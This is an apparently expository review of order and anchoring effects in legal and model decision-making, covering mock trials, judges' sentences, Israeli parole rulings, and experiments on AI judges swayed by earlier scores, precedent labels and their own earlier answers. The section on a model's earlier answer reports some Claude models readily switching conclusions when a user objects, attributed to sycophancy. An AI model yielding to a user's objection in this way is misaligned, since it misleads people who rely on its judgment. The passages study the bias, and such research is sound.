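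In the second condition, people gave one opinion after the first side's evidence and another after the second, so it was not quite a single judgment at the end. In a follow-up, 93 people judged the first side item by item and the second side all at once. The average estimate was 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Based on the published test statistic, the data are compatible with anything from about 4 points of primacy to 15 points of recency. The upper end is as large as the effect in the safe-theft case, so the follow-up is only weak evidence that order had no effect.

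The number of judgments cannot be the whole explanation, because half the participants in the safe-theft experiments gave no opinion until the end and still showed recency. The results may differ because Qiao and Lagnado changed two things together. People who judged step by step also saw the items one at a time, while the others had all four of a side's items in front of them. Participants in the study by Engel and colleagues saw each item once and could not return to it, so recency may depend on whether people can look at a side's evidence as a whole. An experiment that used the same case and showed items one at a time, but asked for only one opinion, would separate the effect of presentation from that of repeated judgment.

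Background knowledge may also matter. In 1998 Kerstholt and Jackson found a recency effect whenever people gave an estimate after each item of evidence. When people gave one estimate at the end, the effect appeared only if they had received background information about the case. Without that information, the early evidence weighed more, according to *Serial effects of evidence on legal decision-making* (Enescu and Kuhn, 2012). The suggested reason is that people with no background information use the first evidence as a frame for what follows.

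A later result also weakens the medical example from the previous section. Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) revisited the diagnosis task that Bergus and colleagues had given to physicians, but presented the information differently and found no order effect. As one possible explanation, they noted that Bergus and colleagues had asked for an initial estimate, which may have acted as an anchor.

### Experiments in which the first side won

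Some older experiments found clear primacy. In mock rape trials, D. C. Pennington (1982) put each side's strongest witnesses at the start of its case. Jurors acquitted more often when the defence witnesses came first and the prosecution followed immediately. With an overnight break between the two sides, the result reversed and the later side gained. Pennington attributed the reversal to jurors remembering the first side less well after a night's sleep. If that is right, an experiment done in one sitting may even show the opposite of the order effect in a week-long trial.

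Stone (1969) also found primacy, even though the jurors marked a tentative verdict after each side's case. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that step-by-step judgment leads to recency. Insko (1962) found that the order effect depended on whether each side addressed the other's evidence. Recency appeared when only the second side answered the other's points. In that design, the second side benefits from a better argument as well as from speaking later.

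No experiment with a realistic trial can present the defence before any accusation, because participants already know the charge. In 1938 Weld and Roff read out eleven witness statements from a real trial to 50 people, who rated guilt after each one. After hearing only the charge, 33 of the 50 thought the defendant was guilty. The researchers tested four witness orders and found a recency effect in all of them, whichever side the last witnesses favoured.

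### Story order against witness order

Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie kept each side's evidence together and changed the order within it. In story order, the evidence followed the sequence of events as that side described them. The comparison order broke up the story, as happens when each witness in turn covers different parts of the events.

Each side won more verdicts when its own evidence came in story order. Kuhn and Enescu (2007), in *Sentencing*, attribute this to how easily jurors could picture the act, who did it and what that person intended. Story order also had an advantage over arrangement by legal issue, and Pennington and Hastie argued that better memory for particular items could not explain that advantage.

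These results do not conflict with Qiao and Lagnado's finding that which side went first made no reliable difference when people read each side's evidence as a block. Both orders kept each side's four items in the same sequence, so neither order disrupted a side's story. A party that speaks last but has to call its witnesses in a confusing order could gain from going last and lose more from the broken narrative. Experiments that only swap the two sides do not measure that loss.

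### What happens with judges

Judges have training and experience that students lack, and they often have to give reasons. Enescu and Kuhn tested whether this protects them from order effects by sending a 20-minute film of a mock trial to all 1,831 criminal judges in Switzerland. The film showed a driver accused of negligently injuring a motorcyclist and failing in his duties after the accident. A forensic expert testified that paint samples from the car and the motorcycle matched with high probability. A council employee, who was the driver's friend, gave him an alibi, and a teacher who did not know him reported seeing a car of a different colour. The researchers filmed the three witnesses in all six possible orders and asked each judge to watch one version once.

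Only 208 judges replied, or 11% of those asked. About half were professional judges, and the rest were lay judges without legal training. One left the questions about the case blank, and 36 of the other 207 (17%) convicted. Kuhn and Enescu give the verdicts for each version, so readers can work out how convictions varied with each witness's place in the order.

| Witness | Convictions when heard first | When heard second | When heard last |
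|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic expert (prosecution) | 15 of 74 (20%) | 10 of 76 (13%) | 11 of 57 (19%) |
| Council employee (defence) | 6 of 59 (10%) | 12 of 75 (16%) | 18 of 73 (25%) |
| Teacher (defence) | 15 of 74 (20%) | 14 of 56 (25%) | 7 of 77 (9%) |

The researchers inferred a recency effect because judges convicted least often when the teacher testified last (p = 0.04). But the other defence witness helped the driver most when testifying first, a tendency towards primacy (p = 0.09), and it made no reliable difference when the expert testified (p = 0.47).

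The teacher's result also comes largely from one version of the film. None of the 35 judges who saw the employee, then the expert, then the teacher convicted. Without that version, the conviction rate is 17% when the teacher comes last and 22% in the other versions. All the judges at a given court also received the same version, so that they wouldn't discover there were others. Judges who work together may share habits, in which case the 207 replies carry less information than 207 independent ones, and the p-value of 0.04 overstates the evidence.

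The row for the expert is the closest match to the experiments with mock jurors, since there the incriminating evidence moves from first to last. The conviction rate hardly changed, at 20% and 19%, but the margin of error was about 14 points either way, so there could still be a moderate effect. The case was also fairly one-sided for these judges, 83% of whom acquitted, which left less room for order to change the outcome than in a close case.

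Wojciechowski and colleagues found a much clearer recency effect in Poland. They gave summaries of six real criminal cases to 40 criminal judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half, and participants rated guilt from 1 to 10. After the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, judges rated the same defendant 0.14 higher when the incriminating half came last, a little over one point on the original scale. The difference was 0.12 for prosecutors, 0.08 for defence attorneys and 0.21 for lay people.

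The effect was smaller in all three professional groups than in lay people, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). With 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, the experiment had little power to detect a difference. It is good evidence that the order of evidence affects judges too, but it doesn't establish whether training reduces the effect.

For half of each participant's cases, Wojciechowski and colleagues also asked for a rating after the first half of the evidence. This made the final rating more extreme in the direction of the second half. For example, participants who rated a defendant after reading incriminating evidence, and then read exonerating evidence, gave a lower final rating of guilt than those who read the same evidence without the interim rating. Engel and colleagues found no reliable difference when they asked students for an interim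 leaning. The two tasks differed in several ways, including that the students chose between guilty and not guilty while the Polish participants placed each defendant on a scale.

The Polish participants read printed booklets when and where they chose, so nobody could check that they read the two halves in the intended order. The first author, a practising attorney, recruited the professionals through personal contacts. A controlled laboratory version with psychology students again found a recency effect, which makes careless reading a less likely explanation for the result.

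The table compares the size of the effect across the main experiments. A positive number means people judged the defendant more harshly when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first.

| Experiment | Deciders | Change in rated guilt | Change in convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engel and colleagues, second study | 332 mock jurors, in three orders | +11 to +15 points | about +25 points |
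| Qiao and Lagnado, item by item | 81 lay people | +19 points | increase (p = 0.01) |
| Qiao and Lagnado, each side as a set | 78 lay people | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Maegherman and colleagues | 407 law students | increase | no effect |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | 40 lay people | +21 points | not asked |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | 40 judges | +14 points | not asked |
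| Enescu and Kuhn, expert's place | 207 judges | not asked | −1 point |

The effect was clear among judges who gave only ratings, but not among those who gave verdicts. Because the student experiments produced such different results for ratings and verdicts, the Polish figures cannot be treated as a measure of the effect on judges' verdicts.

### The order of whole cases

Troop and Lagnado studied how people decide two similar cases one after the other. In their first study, 199 lay people played a judge ruling on whether a patient could lawfully end his life in hospital so that others could receive his organs. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and long-term depression in the other. When the multiple sclerosis case came first, 62% granted the application, compared with 39% when it followed the depression case, which most people refused. Approval in the depression case changed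 less, from 21% when it came first to 9% when it came second.

In the second study, mock jurors judged two cases about starving sailors who had killed and eaten a crewmate, and their verdicts in the later case shifted away from their verdicts in the earlier one. In one case, the captain and the mate killed a sleeping apprentice. In the other, the crew drew lots and the captain lost. People judged the lottery case more leniently. Of those who judged it first, 82% convicted the apprentice's killers, compared with 71% of those who judged the apprentice case first (p = 0.07). A third study with 300 people found a larger gap, 92% against 71%, which was very unlikely to be due to chance.

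An order effect between cases is easier to defend than one within a single case. Jurors who hear the same evidence in different orders all have the same information by the time they reach a verdict. But only people who decide the apprentice case second have already seen that the crew could have drawn lots. A reasonable juror might blame the killers more after realising this.

Troop and Lagnado tested that explanation in the third study by having the prosecutor point out the possibility of a lottery to people who judged only the apprentice case. The conviction rate was 75%, only slightly higher than the 71% without the remark. Either the information was not what mattered, or one neutral sentence from a prosecutor affects people much less than deciding a whole case about it. People were also poor at reporting their own reasoning. In the second study, 61% said that the first case had not influenced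 them, but 31% of these people gave different verdicts in the two cases.

Longer sequences may show another pattern. *Best to Be Last* reports that lay people in three experiments became more lenient later in a series of legal decisions. The two-case experiments cannot reveal such a drift, because the direction of their effects depended on which case came before.

### What a mock trial leaves out

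Almost all of these participants decided alone, whereas a jury has to discuss the case and agree. Discussion might weaken an order effect, if one juror reminds the others of something from the first day, or it might strengthen the effect. JD Supra, a legal news site, describes a mock trial in which jurors could discuss the case before they had heard all the evidence. The evidence they heard after that discussion influenced the verdict more than the evidence they heard before it. Troop and Lagnado also tested group decisions and concluded that case order effects extend to groups, but their pairs of cases do not show how a jury handles conflicting testimony.

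The films and booklets also took only between about ten minutes and an hour, while a contested trial can last for weeks. Trial evidence is also rarely divided into one half that points to guilt and another that points to innocence. A defence lawyer cross-examines the prosecution's witnesses as they appear, so the order is closer to Engel and colleagues' balanced order than to either extreme. Engel and colleagues accept that the long procedure before closing speeches may cancel the effect they found. The overnight break in Pennington's study is a reason to think that a longer trial could instead increase recency.

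These verdicts also had no consequences for a real defendant. Real stakes might make deciders more careful, or the emotion of a violent case might make the last speaker more persuasive, and Engel and colleagues explicitly allow for the second possibility. Mock trials therefore show that order can change how people judge a case, but the effect sizes they produce can't be applied to a real courtroom.

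In the laboratory version of their experiment, Wojciechowski and colleagues brought the students back after three weeks to judge the same six cases again. They changed the names and either the order of the evidence or the number of ratings. Recency appeared again, but the effect of the interim rating did not. Many students recognised the cases, so they may not have judged them with a fresh mind.

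## Experiments on numbers and rulings seen first

Deciders often learn someone else's conclusion before they reach their own. For example, a prosecutor may have demanded a sentence, an earlier reviewer may have given a score, or a colleague may have refused a similar claim. Anchoring experiments vary that conclusion and keep the evidence the same. These experiments are relevant to order effects because a court or an operator can often choose whether the decider sees the conclusion before the evidence, after it, or not at all.

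### Dice and criminal sentences

The best-known legal experiment comes from *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. Junior lawyers read a file about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then set the prosecutor's demand, in months, by throwing dice that were loaded to always give three or nine. The lawyers wrote the number down, said whether it was too low, too high or about right, and chose a sentence.

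*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawyers gave sentences averaging 5.28 months after seeing the number three and 7.81 months after seeing the number nine. Yet *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that 79% of the lawyers had described the number as irrelevant to their decision. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues later repeated the test on a model.

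Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience also gave longer sentences after a higher number, although the instructions stated that the number was random. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes another experiment, in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months. Experience made judges more certain of their sentences but did not reduce the effect.

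These experiments ask participants whether a demand is too high or too low before they choose a sentence, which nobody asks of a judge in court. Participants may then choose a sentence partly to be consistent with their answer. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point to a study by Englich in which a courtroom spectator shouted what the sentence should be, which had no effect on people who did not have to evaluate it first.

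### Two demands in one trial

In a German criminal trial, the prosecution demands a sentence first and the defence then recommends its own. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack reported in 2005 that the prosecution's demand also shifts the defence lawyer's recommendation towards it, apparently without the lawyer noticing. Englich concluded that defendants might be better off if their lawyers spoke first. Speaking last would then be a disadvantage, even though later material carries more weight in most experiments on evidence.

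Some researchers have also suspected that the first demand influences the judge more. Imhoff and Nickolaus tested this with 475 law students, who read a manslaughter file and the closing speeches of both sides. Each student saw one of three pairs of demands, in one of two orders.

| Prosecution demand | Defence demand | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
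| 105 months | 75 months | 89.5 months | 87.9 months |
| 153 months | 75 months | 102.9 months | 102.6 months |
| 153 months | 27 months | 84.7 months | 85.8 months |

Both demands affected the sentence, but their order had no detectable effect. When the prosecution asked for 48 months more, sentences rose by 13 months if it spoke first and by 15 if it spoke second. When the defence asked for 48 months less, they fell by 17 months if it spoke first and by 18 if it spoke second. Across the three pairs, putting the prosecution first added an average of 0.2 months, with a margin of error of about 4.5 months. A large advantage for the first speaker is therefore unlikely in this setting, though a difference of a few months is possible.

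Sentences also varied much more between students when the demands were far apart. When the prosecution's demand came first, the standard deviation was 14 months for demands 30 months apart and 31 months for demands 126 months apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students followed the high number and others the low one, instead of each choosing a sentence in between. If a defense lawyer answers an extreme demand with an equally extreme one, the sentence may be fair on average but less predictable.

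The 2005 finding and this one are compatible, because Imhoff and Nickolaus wrote the defence's recommendation themselves, whereas in a real trial the lawyer chooses it, or can at least revise it, after hearing the prosecution. Under their statistical model, each month the defence adds to its recommendation lengthens the sentence by 0.365 months. If hearing the prosecution first raises the recommendation by 10 months, the sentence would be nearly 4 months longer, even if the order of speaking didn't affect the judge. Imhoff and Nickolaus doubt that experienced lawyers are so easily influenced. To guard against the effect, a lawyer can write down the recommendation before the prosecution speaks.

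The students could also turn back to the first demand, which may have weakened any order effect. Imhoff and Nickolaus defend this design by arguing that German judges take notes and have both numbers in front of them when they decide.

### The effect across many studies

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants. The effect, measured in standard deviations ($d$), was 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in those that only compared a high anchor with a low one. The second figure should be larger, because the two anchors pull answers in opposite directions. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.91 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the high number gives a higher answer than one who saw the low number about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

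Bystranowski and colleagues found signs of publication bias, so the true effects may be smaller. They also found only preliminary evidence that legal expertise and the relevance of the number affect how strong anchoring is.

Anchoring in law looks about as strong as anchoring elsewhere. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from all fields, reports an average of 0.825 on a nearly identical measure (Hedges' $g$). The effect remained large after a correction for extensive publication bias. About 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular setting. The effect was weaker or absent when the number was random, when people had an incentive to be accurate, or when researchers tried to counter the bias.

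The result for random numbers makes the dice experiment look unusual. Imhoff and Nickolaus also cite a 2015 experiment by Glöckner and Englich in which a relevant demand had an effect and a clearly irrelevant one had none. It is safer to conclude that the parties' demands affect the sentences lawyers choose, while arbitrary numbers do so only under some conditions.

It is also unclear what the number changes. In one theory, a high demand brings to mind facts that fit it, which makes the crime look worse. In another, the person's view of the crime stays the same, and the demand only changes which figure seems to express that view. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, reports experiments with over 600 trial judges in three countries, in which judges gave shorter sentences when they had to express them in months instead of years. This result fits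 the second theory. But that theory does not easily explain a study by Chapman and Bornstein (1996), in which a higher claim for damages also made people think it more likely that the defendant had caused the injury. If a figure can affect liability as well as the award, hiding it until after the ruling on liability would protect the defendant from part of its influence.

### Irrelevant numbers and models

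Imperatrice and colleagues adapted the dice experiment for Jev, a typed decision model. They gave Jev a line stating the sum of two dice, followed by a shoplifting case, and had it rate the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. The average was 6.25 months after a three and 6.55 after a nine. The difference was 0.30 months, compared with 2.53 among the junior lawyers.

The two tests differed because the lawyers treated the dice as a prosecutor's demand and had to evaluate it, whereas nothing in Jev's prompt connected the dice with the sentence. The average sentence also varied irregularly with the dice sum, falling as the sum rose from 2 to 4 and generally rising only from 5 onwards.

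Older models are more susceptible, at least to numbers that appear in a question. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in two ways. For some questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway, and then asked for the answer. They put other questions after an unrelated statement, such as that a slot machine had stopped on 114. The numbers clearly affected answers to 22% to 61% of all questions, depending on the model. GPT-4o was affected on 37% of the questions with a comparison but only 13% of those with an unrelated number.

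*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) looked at the probabilities that six small models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%. A higher anchor usually shifted the probabilities towards higher answers, though the size of the shift varied widely. These models are unlikely to be used to judge claims today.

Huang and colleagues also tried several remedies on two small models. Telling a model to think carefully did not help. Providing background knowledge about the question raised one model's share of anchored questions from 35% to 51%. The most promising remedy had the model set out a standard for answering, reconsider, and then answer. This lowered the share from 35% to 25% in one model but left the other at about 40%. The two large reasoning models in the main test, which work through a problem before they answer, had the lowest shares of anchored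 questions overall, at 22% and 25%.

### Model judges shown an earlier score

A score from an earlier review is a more realistic anchor. Software often has a model grade a piece of work, returns the work for revision, and then has a model grade the new version with the old score still in the context. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, August 2026) reports how such a score affected eight model judges.

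The judges graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, they saw only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In another, they also saw a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and a prior score. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew the prior score at random from scores below 4, because in practice only rejected work is resubmitted.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower grades when they saw the note. The average grade fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of gradings that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Grades for code reviews changed least, by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing.

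Results on one creative text suggest that GPT-4.1 reacted more to the earlier rejection than to the earlier score. The average grade it gave fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, and was nearly the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summary, a lower earlier score led to a lower grade. The note also contained more than the score, so the experiment cannot show which part of it affected the grade.

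Kapetanovic and colleagues then studied real decisions, using 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three compliance categories. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of those errors when it saw only the message, but 11% when it also saw the wrong label. Telling it that the case was a revision, without giving the label, did not reduce corrections. The researchers attached a wrong label to each of the other 219 messages, which the older model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76% to 68%, and it adopted the wrong label for 17 of the 167 it had classified correctly without a label.

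Every label in that test was wrong, so it measures the harm of following an earlier label but not the benefit. The older model had been right on about half the messages. If its errors fell evenly on the other two categories, its label would double the odds that the category was correct, and a careful reviewer who knew this would give the label some weight. The experiment cannot show whether GPT-4.1 gave the labels too much weight.

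Neither remedy worked in every test. On the summary, a warning to ignore earlier scores left the drop about the same (0.46 points with the warning, 0.43 without), and an instruction to reason step by step increased it to 0.63. On the compliance messages, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy, though seven messages still changed to the wrong label. When the reviewer doesn't need the earlier score, removing it from the context avoids the problem.

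### Earlier verdicts and past rulings

A context may also contain decisions about other cases. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested the situation raised at the start, in which a user submits many claims in one conversation. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions. The earlier answers were 90% "yes" in one main condition and 90% "no" in the other.

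The history changed the probability of a given verdict by about 5 percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as strong on close cases, meaning items that the model answered inconsistently even without a history. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty, and their position in the conversation made no difference. Temkit describes the change as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, but such a pull should give a positive score under the formula in *AMEL*, and the reported average is negative. The direction of the effect is therefore less certain than its size.

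In that experiment, the earlier verdicts came with earlier facts, so a run of refusals was also a run of clearly bad items. Yao, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) separated the effects of verdicts and facts in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave models a written policy, a refund or claim request, and three similar past cases. The requests were close calls, which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had approved in some tries and denied in others when it saw no past cases.

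In one example, a customer wants a refund for a co-op game after an update removed the co-op mode. The customer has played for three hours, and the policy guarantees a refund only for under two hours of play. DeepSeek approved the request in zero of six tries when the three past cases ended in "deny", and in all six when the same cases ended in "approve".

The next table gives DeepSeek's approval rates over 65 such requests. The columns show whether the facts of the past cases supported approval or refusal under the policy. The rows show the decision recorded for those cases, which the researchers could change independently of the facts.

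| Recorded decision | Facts support approval | Facts support refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44% | 74% |
| None | 33% | 59% |
| Deny | 6% | 29% |

With no past cases, DeepSeek approved 55% of the time. Changing the decisions recorded in past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 42 percentage points on average. Strong facts in the past cases had the opposite effect, lowering approval by 26 points compared with weak facts when no decisions were recorded. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 33 and 21 points.

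Part of this pattern matches familiar legal reasoning. If the company has approved a weaker claim, it should approve this one, and if it has denied a stronger claim, it should deny this one. The highest and lowest rates in the table come from those two cases. However, this reasoning needs a recorded decision, so it cannot explain why the facts still mattered when no decision was recorded.

Three people judged 40 of the requests from the policy alone. The strong cases lowered approval about as much for requests these people would have approved (25 points) as for those they would have denied (23 points). If the strong cases had revealed a real weakness in the requests, they should have lowered approval mainly for those that deserved refusal. Another explanation is contrast with the past cases, as in the two cases about the starving sailors.

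The effect of the recorded decisions depended heavily on how similar the past cases were to the new one. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, changing their decisions moved approval by only 9 points, while changing their facts still moved it by 22. If few past cases closely match the new one, a run of strong claims could therefore make a model less generous, even when every decision in the archive is correct.

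The two opposing effects may also explain why Temkit's average was so small. A history of refused items contains refusals, which make another refusal more likely, and weak items, which make the next one look better. Yao and colleagues ran a similar test in which DeepSeek first decided three clear cases itself. Approval was 9 points lower after three strong cases than after three weak ones, but the margin of error ran from 27 points lower to 5 points higher.

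A wrong decision in the archive can affect decisions on new cases. When Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the stored decisions at random, DeepSeek's decisions shifted by 18 points in the direction of the errors. They removed most of that shift by having a model decide each past case afresh before showing it, but this check introduced new errors, and on a stricter measure it missed the target they had set in advance. Temkit's remedy, a fresh context for every item, is simpler, but it doesn't help an organisation that wants the model to consult past cases.

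### A model's own earlier answer

Suppose the homeowner in the roof dispute gives a model only the agreed facts and asks who should win, and the model names the homeowner. The homeowner then receives the roofer's page and pastes it into the same conversation. The model's context now contains both its earlier conclusion and an argument against it.

Suttle and Lillis tested this using the split appeals from their main experiment. They first asked each model to decide a case from the facts and the legal question. They then gave it an argument for the other side, either in a new prompt with the facts or as the user's reply in the original conversation, which included the model's first answer. They expected the first answer to act as an anchor and make the model harder to persuade.

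| Model | Changed its answer, argument alone | Changed its answer, own conclusion in view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, less reasoning | 18% | 66% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 44% | 75% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| GPT-5 nano, medium reasoning | 70% | 53% |
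| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 7% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less reasoning | 11% | 11% |

All four GPT configurations changed their answer less often when they could see their first conclusion, although GPT-5 nano still changed its answer in most cases. The four Claude configurations changed their answer 31 to 59 percentage points more often when they could see it. Random variation between runs cannot explain this, because Claude Sonnet gave its most common answer at least 95% of the time when it decided the same cases several times without arguments.

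Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. In a conversation, an argument against the model's answer looks like an objection from the user, while in a single prompt it is just part of the file. The experiment changed the presence of the earlier answer and the form of the argument at the same time. Presenting the first answer as another judge's, or the argument as the opposing party's, would help separate the two effects. The Claude and GPT models date from 2025, and their successors may respond differently.

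When someone uses a model to test a case, asking for its view and then objecting can produce a different winner than presenting both arguments at the start. Which argument benefits depends on the model. An advocate who changes a model's answer this way has therefore learned little about the strength of the argument.

### When it is reasonable to follow

Psychologists usually use "anchor" to mean a number, preferably an uninformative one, so that any influence it has is an error. Researchers who study models use the word more loosely, to include scores and labels that could be informative, so a shift toward the anchor in their experiments can be reasonable.

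Statistics offers a benchmark for numbers. If a decider's own estimate has error variance $\sigma^2$ and an earlier, independent estimate has error variance $\tau^2$, the most accurate combination gives the earlier one a weight of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}.$$

An earlier estimate that is as reliable as one's own deserves a weight of one half, and a throw of the dice deserves none. In the sentencing experiments, the weight people actually gave a number is roughly the change in the average sentence divided by the change in the number.

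| Decider and source of the number | Difference between numbers | Difference in sentence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers, dice | 6 months | 2.5 months | 42% |
| Judges, computer science student | 22 months | almost 8 months | about 36% |
| Law students, prosecution's demand | 48 months | 13 to 15 months | 28% to 31% |
| Law students, defence's demand | 48 months | 17 to 18 months | 35% to 38% |
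| Jev, dice | 6 months | 0.3 months | 5% |

People gave the dice at least as much weight as law students gave to the considered demands of two lawyers. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different cases and participants, and only the law students had two demands to weigh. But if people weighed numbers by how much they could learn from them, they should have given the dice far less weight than the law students gave the lawyers' demands. Imhoff and Nickolaus point out that giving weight to both lawyers may be rational, since each knows the law and both sides can accept a sentence between their demands.

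Past rulings can justifiably influence a decision for a different reason. Like cases should be treated alike, even if the decider learns nothing new about the present case from the earlier one. That justifies some of the influence that Yao and colleagues measured, but not where the recorded decision breaks the written policy, because they instructed the model to apply the policy. There is least reason for a model's own earlier answer to influence it. That answer came from the same facts, so it adds no evidence, and under Bayes' rule the counter-argument should have the same effect whether or not the answer is present. By that standard, GPT-5.1's tendency to keep its answer and Claude's tendency to switch readily are both errors.

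None of these experiments on models gave the model a reliability figure for the earlier source and varied it. Doing so would show whether a model gives more weight to a source that is usually right, as it would if it were learning from the earlier opinion rather than being anchored by it.

A second reviewer's job is to catch the first one's errors, and seeing the first opinion can interfere with that even when the opinion is reliable. A reviewer who has seen the first score may agree with it partly because they saw it, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than two matching scores given separately. GPT-4.1 corrected only half as many errors on the compliance messages when it had seen the wrong label.

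## Records from courts and code reviews

Real decisions have consequences that mock trials lack, and records of them can cover thousands of cases decided by people doing their ordinary jobs. But the researcher did not choose the order of the cases, and whoever did may have had a reason connected with the outcome. If a clerk lists claims with complete paperwork first, and those claims succeed more often, the success rate will fall during the day even if the judge would decide each claim the same way at any hour. Researchers can adjust for this if the record shows which claims had complete paperwork, but they cannot adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

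Researchers can also learn little from court records about the effect of evidence order within a trial, because the prosecution nearly always goes first. The best-known studies are instead about the order of whole cases.

### The Israeli parole boards

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli parole judges made over 50 days. Most were on parole requests, and the rest were on requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and took two meal breaks, which split the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a break, the share returned to about 65%.

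Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who have made many decisions tend to make the easier choice of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for approvals, and their written rulings were about half as long. But the researchers did not measure tiredness and could not separate the effect of food from that of rest.

Their conclusion depends on the order of cases being arbitrary, and they gave several reasons to think it was. The judge chose when to take a break and did not know the details of the next case. A prisoner's place in the order depended mainly on when their lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not learn how many cases had gone before or whether the judge had eaten. The decline also persisted after they adjusted for the seriousness of the crime, time served, earlier prison terms and the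 availability of a rehabilitation programme.

### Objections to the parole study

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge, and concluded that the order was not random. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole. The original researchers replied that the decline remained after they adjusted for whether a prisoner had a lawyer. However, Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as steep.

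Glöckner also showed that an unbiased judge could produce much of the pattern. In a simulation, cases arrive in random order and 36% deserve approval. Approvals take longer on average, as they did in the real data. The judge has an hour for each session and postpones any case that looks too long for the time left. With five minutes left, 46% of the cases that deserve refusal would still fit, but only 12% of those that deserve approval. So only about 13% of the cases the judge can still hear end in approval. The postponed cases open the next session and raise the approval rate there. The simulated rate started at about 45% and fell steeply, although the judge decided every case correctly.

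This explanation requires the judge to roughly estimate how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. If the judge instead stops once the time has run out, the decline disappears, because whether a case gets a hearing then depends only on the cases before it. But when Glöckner made successive rulings slightly correlated and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, the same share that Danziger and colleagues left out of their graph, a smaller decline of about 15 percentage points returned. The case that uses up the remaining time is more likely to be long, and therefore an approval, so dropping the final cases removes too many approvals.

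Glöckner estimates that time management could explain a drop of between 15 and 45 points, but does not conclude that order had no effect. Time management does not easily explain why the approval rate was so high at the start of the day, when judges had no cases postponed from an earlier session that morning.

### New data from the same boards

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, collected new files from the same setting. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study. In 804 rulings on parole requests, the approval rate fell from about 60% to about 30% over a session, a much smaller drop than in 2011. This time the researchers kept the last cases of each session. After they adjusted for the judge, the session, the day of the week and the prisoner's record, each later place in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage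 points.

The new data partly support Weinshall-Margel and Shapard. Meier and colleagues checked 12 characteristics and found that only one clearly varied with position: prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer. The decline persisted after they adjusted for this. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that the decline was mainly caused by judges aiming for a certain session length.

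It is still unclear what determined the order of the cases. According to the 2011 study, the order depended on when lawyers arrived, but officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set it at random, with some changes when vans or lawyers were late. Only about 40% of the prisoners in the new data had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times cannot explain most of the order there.

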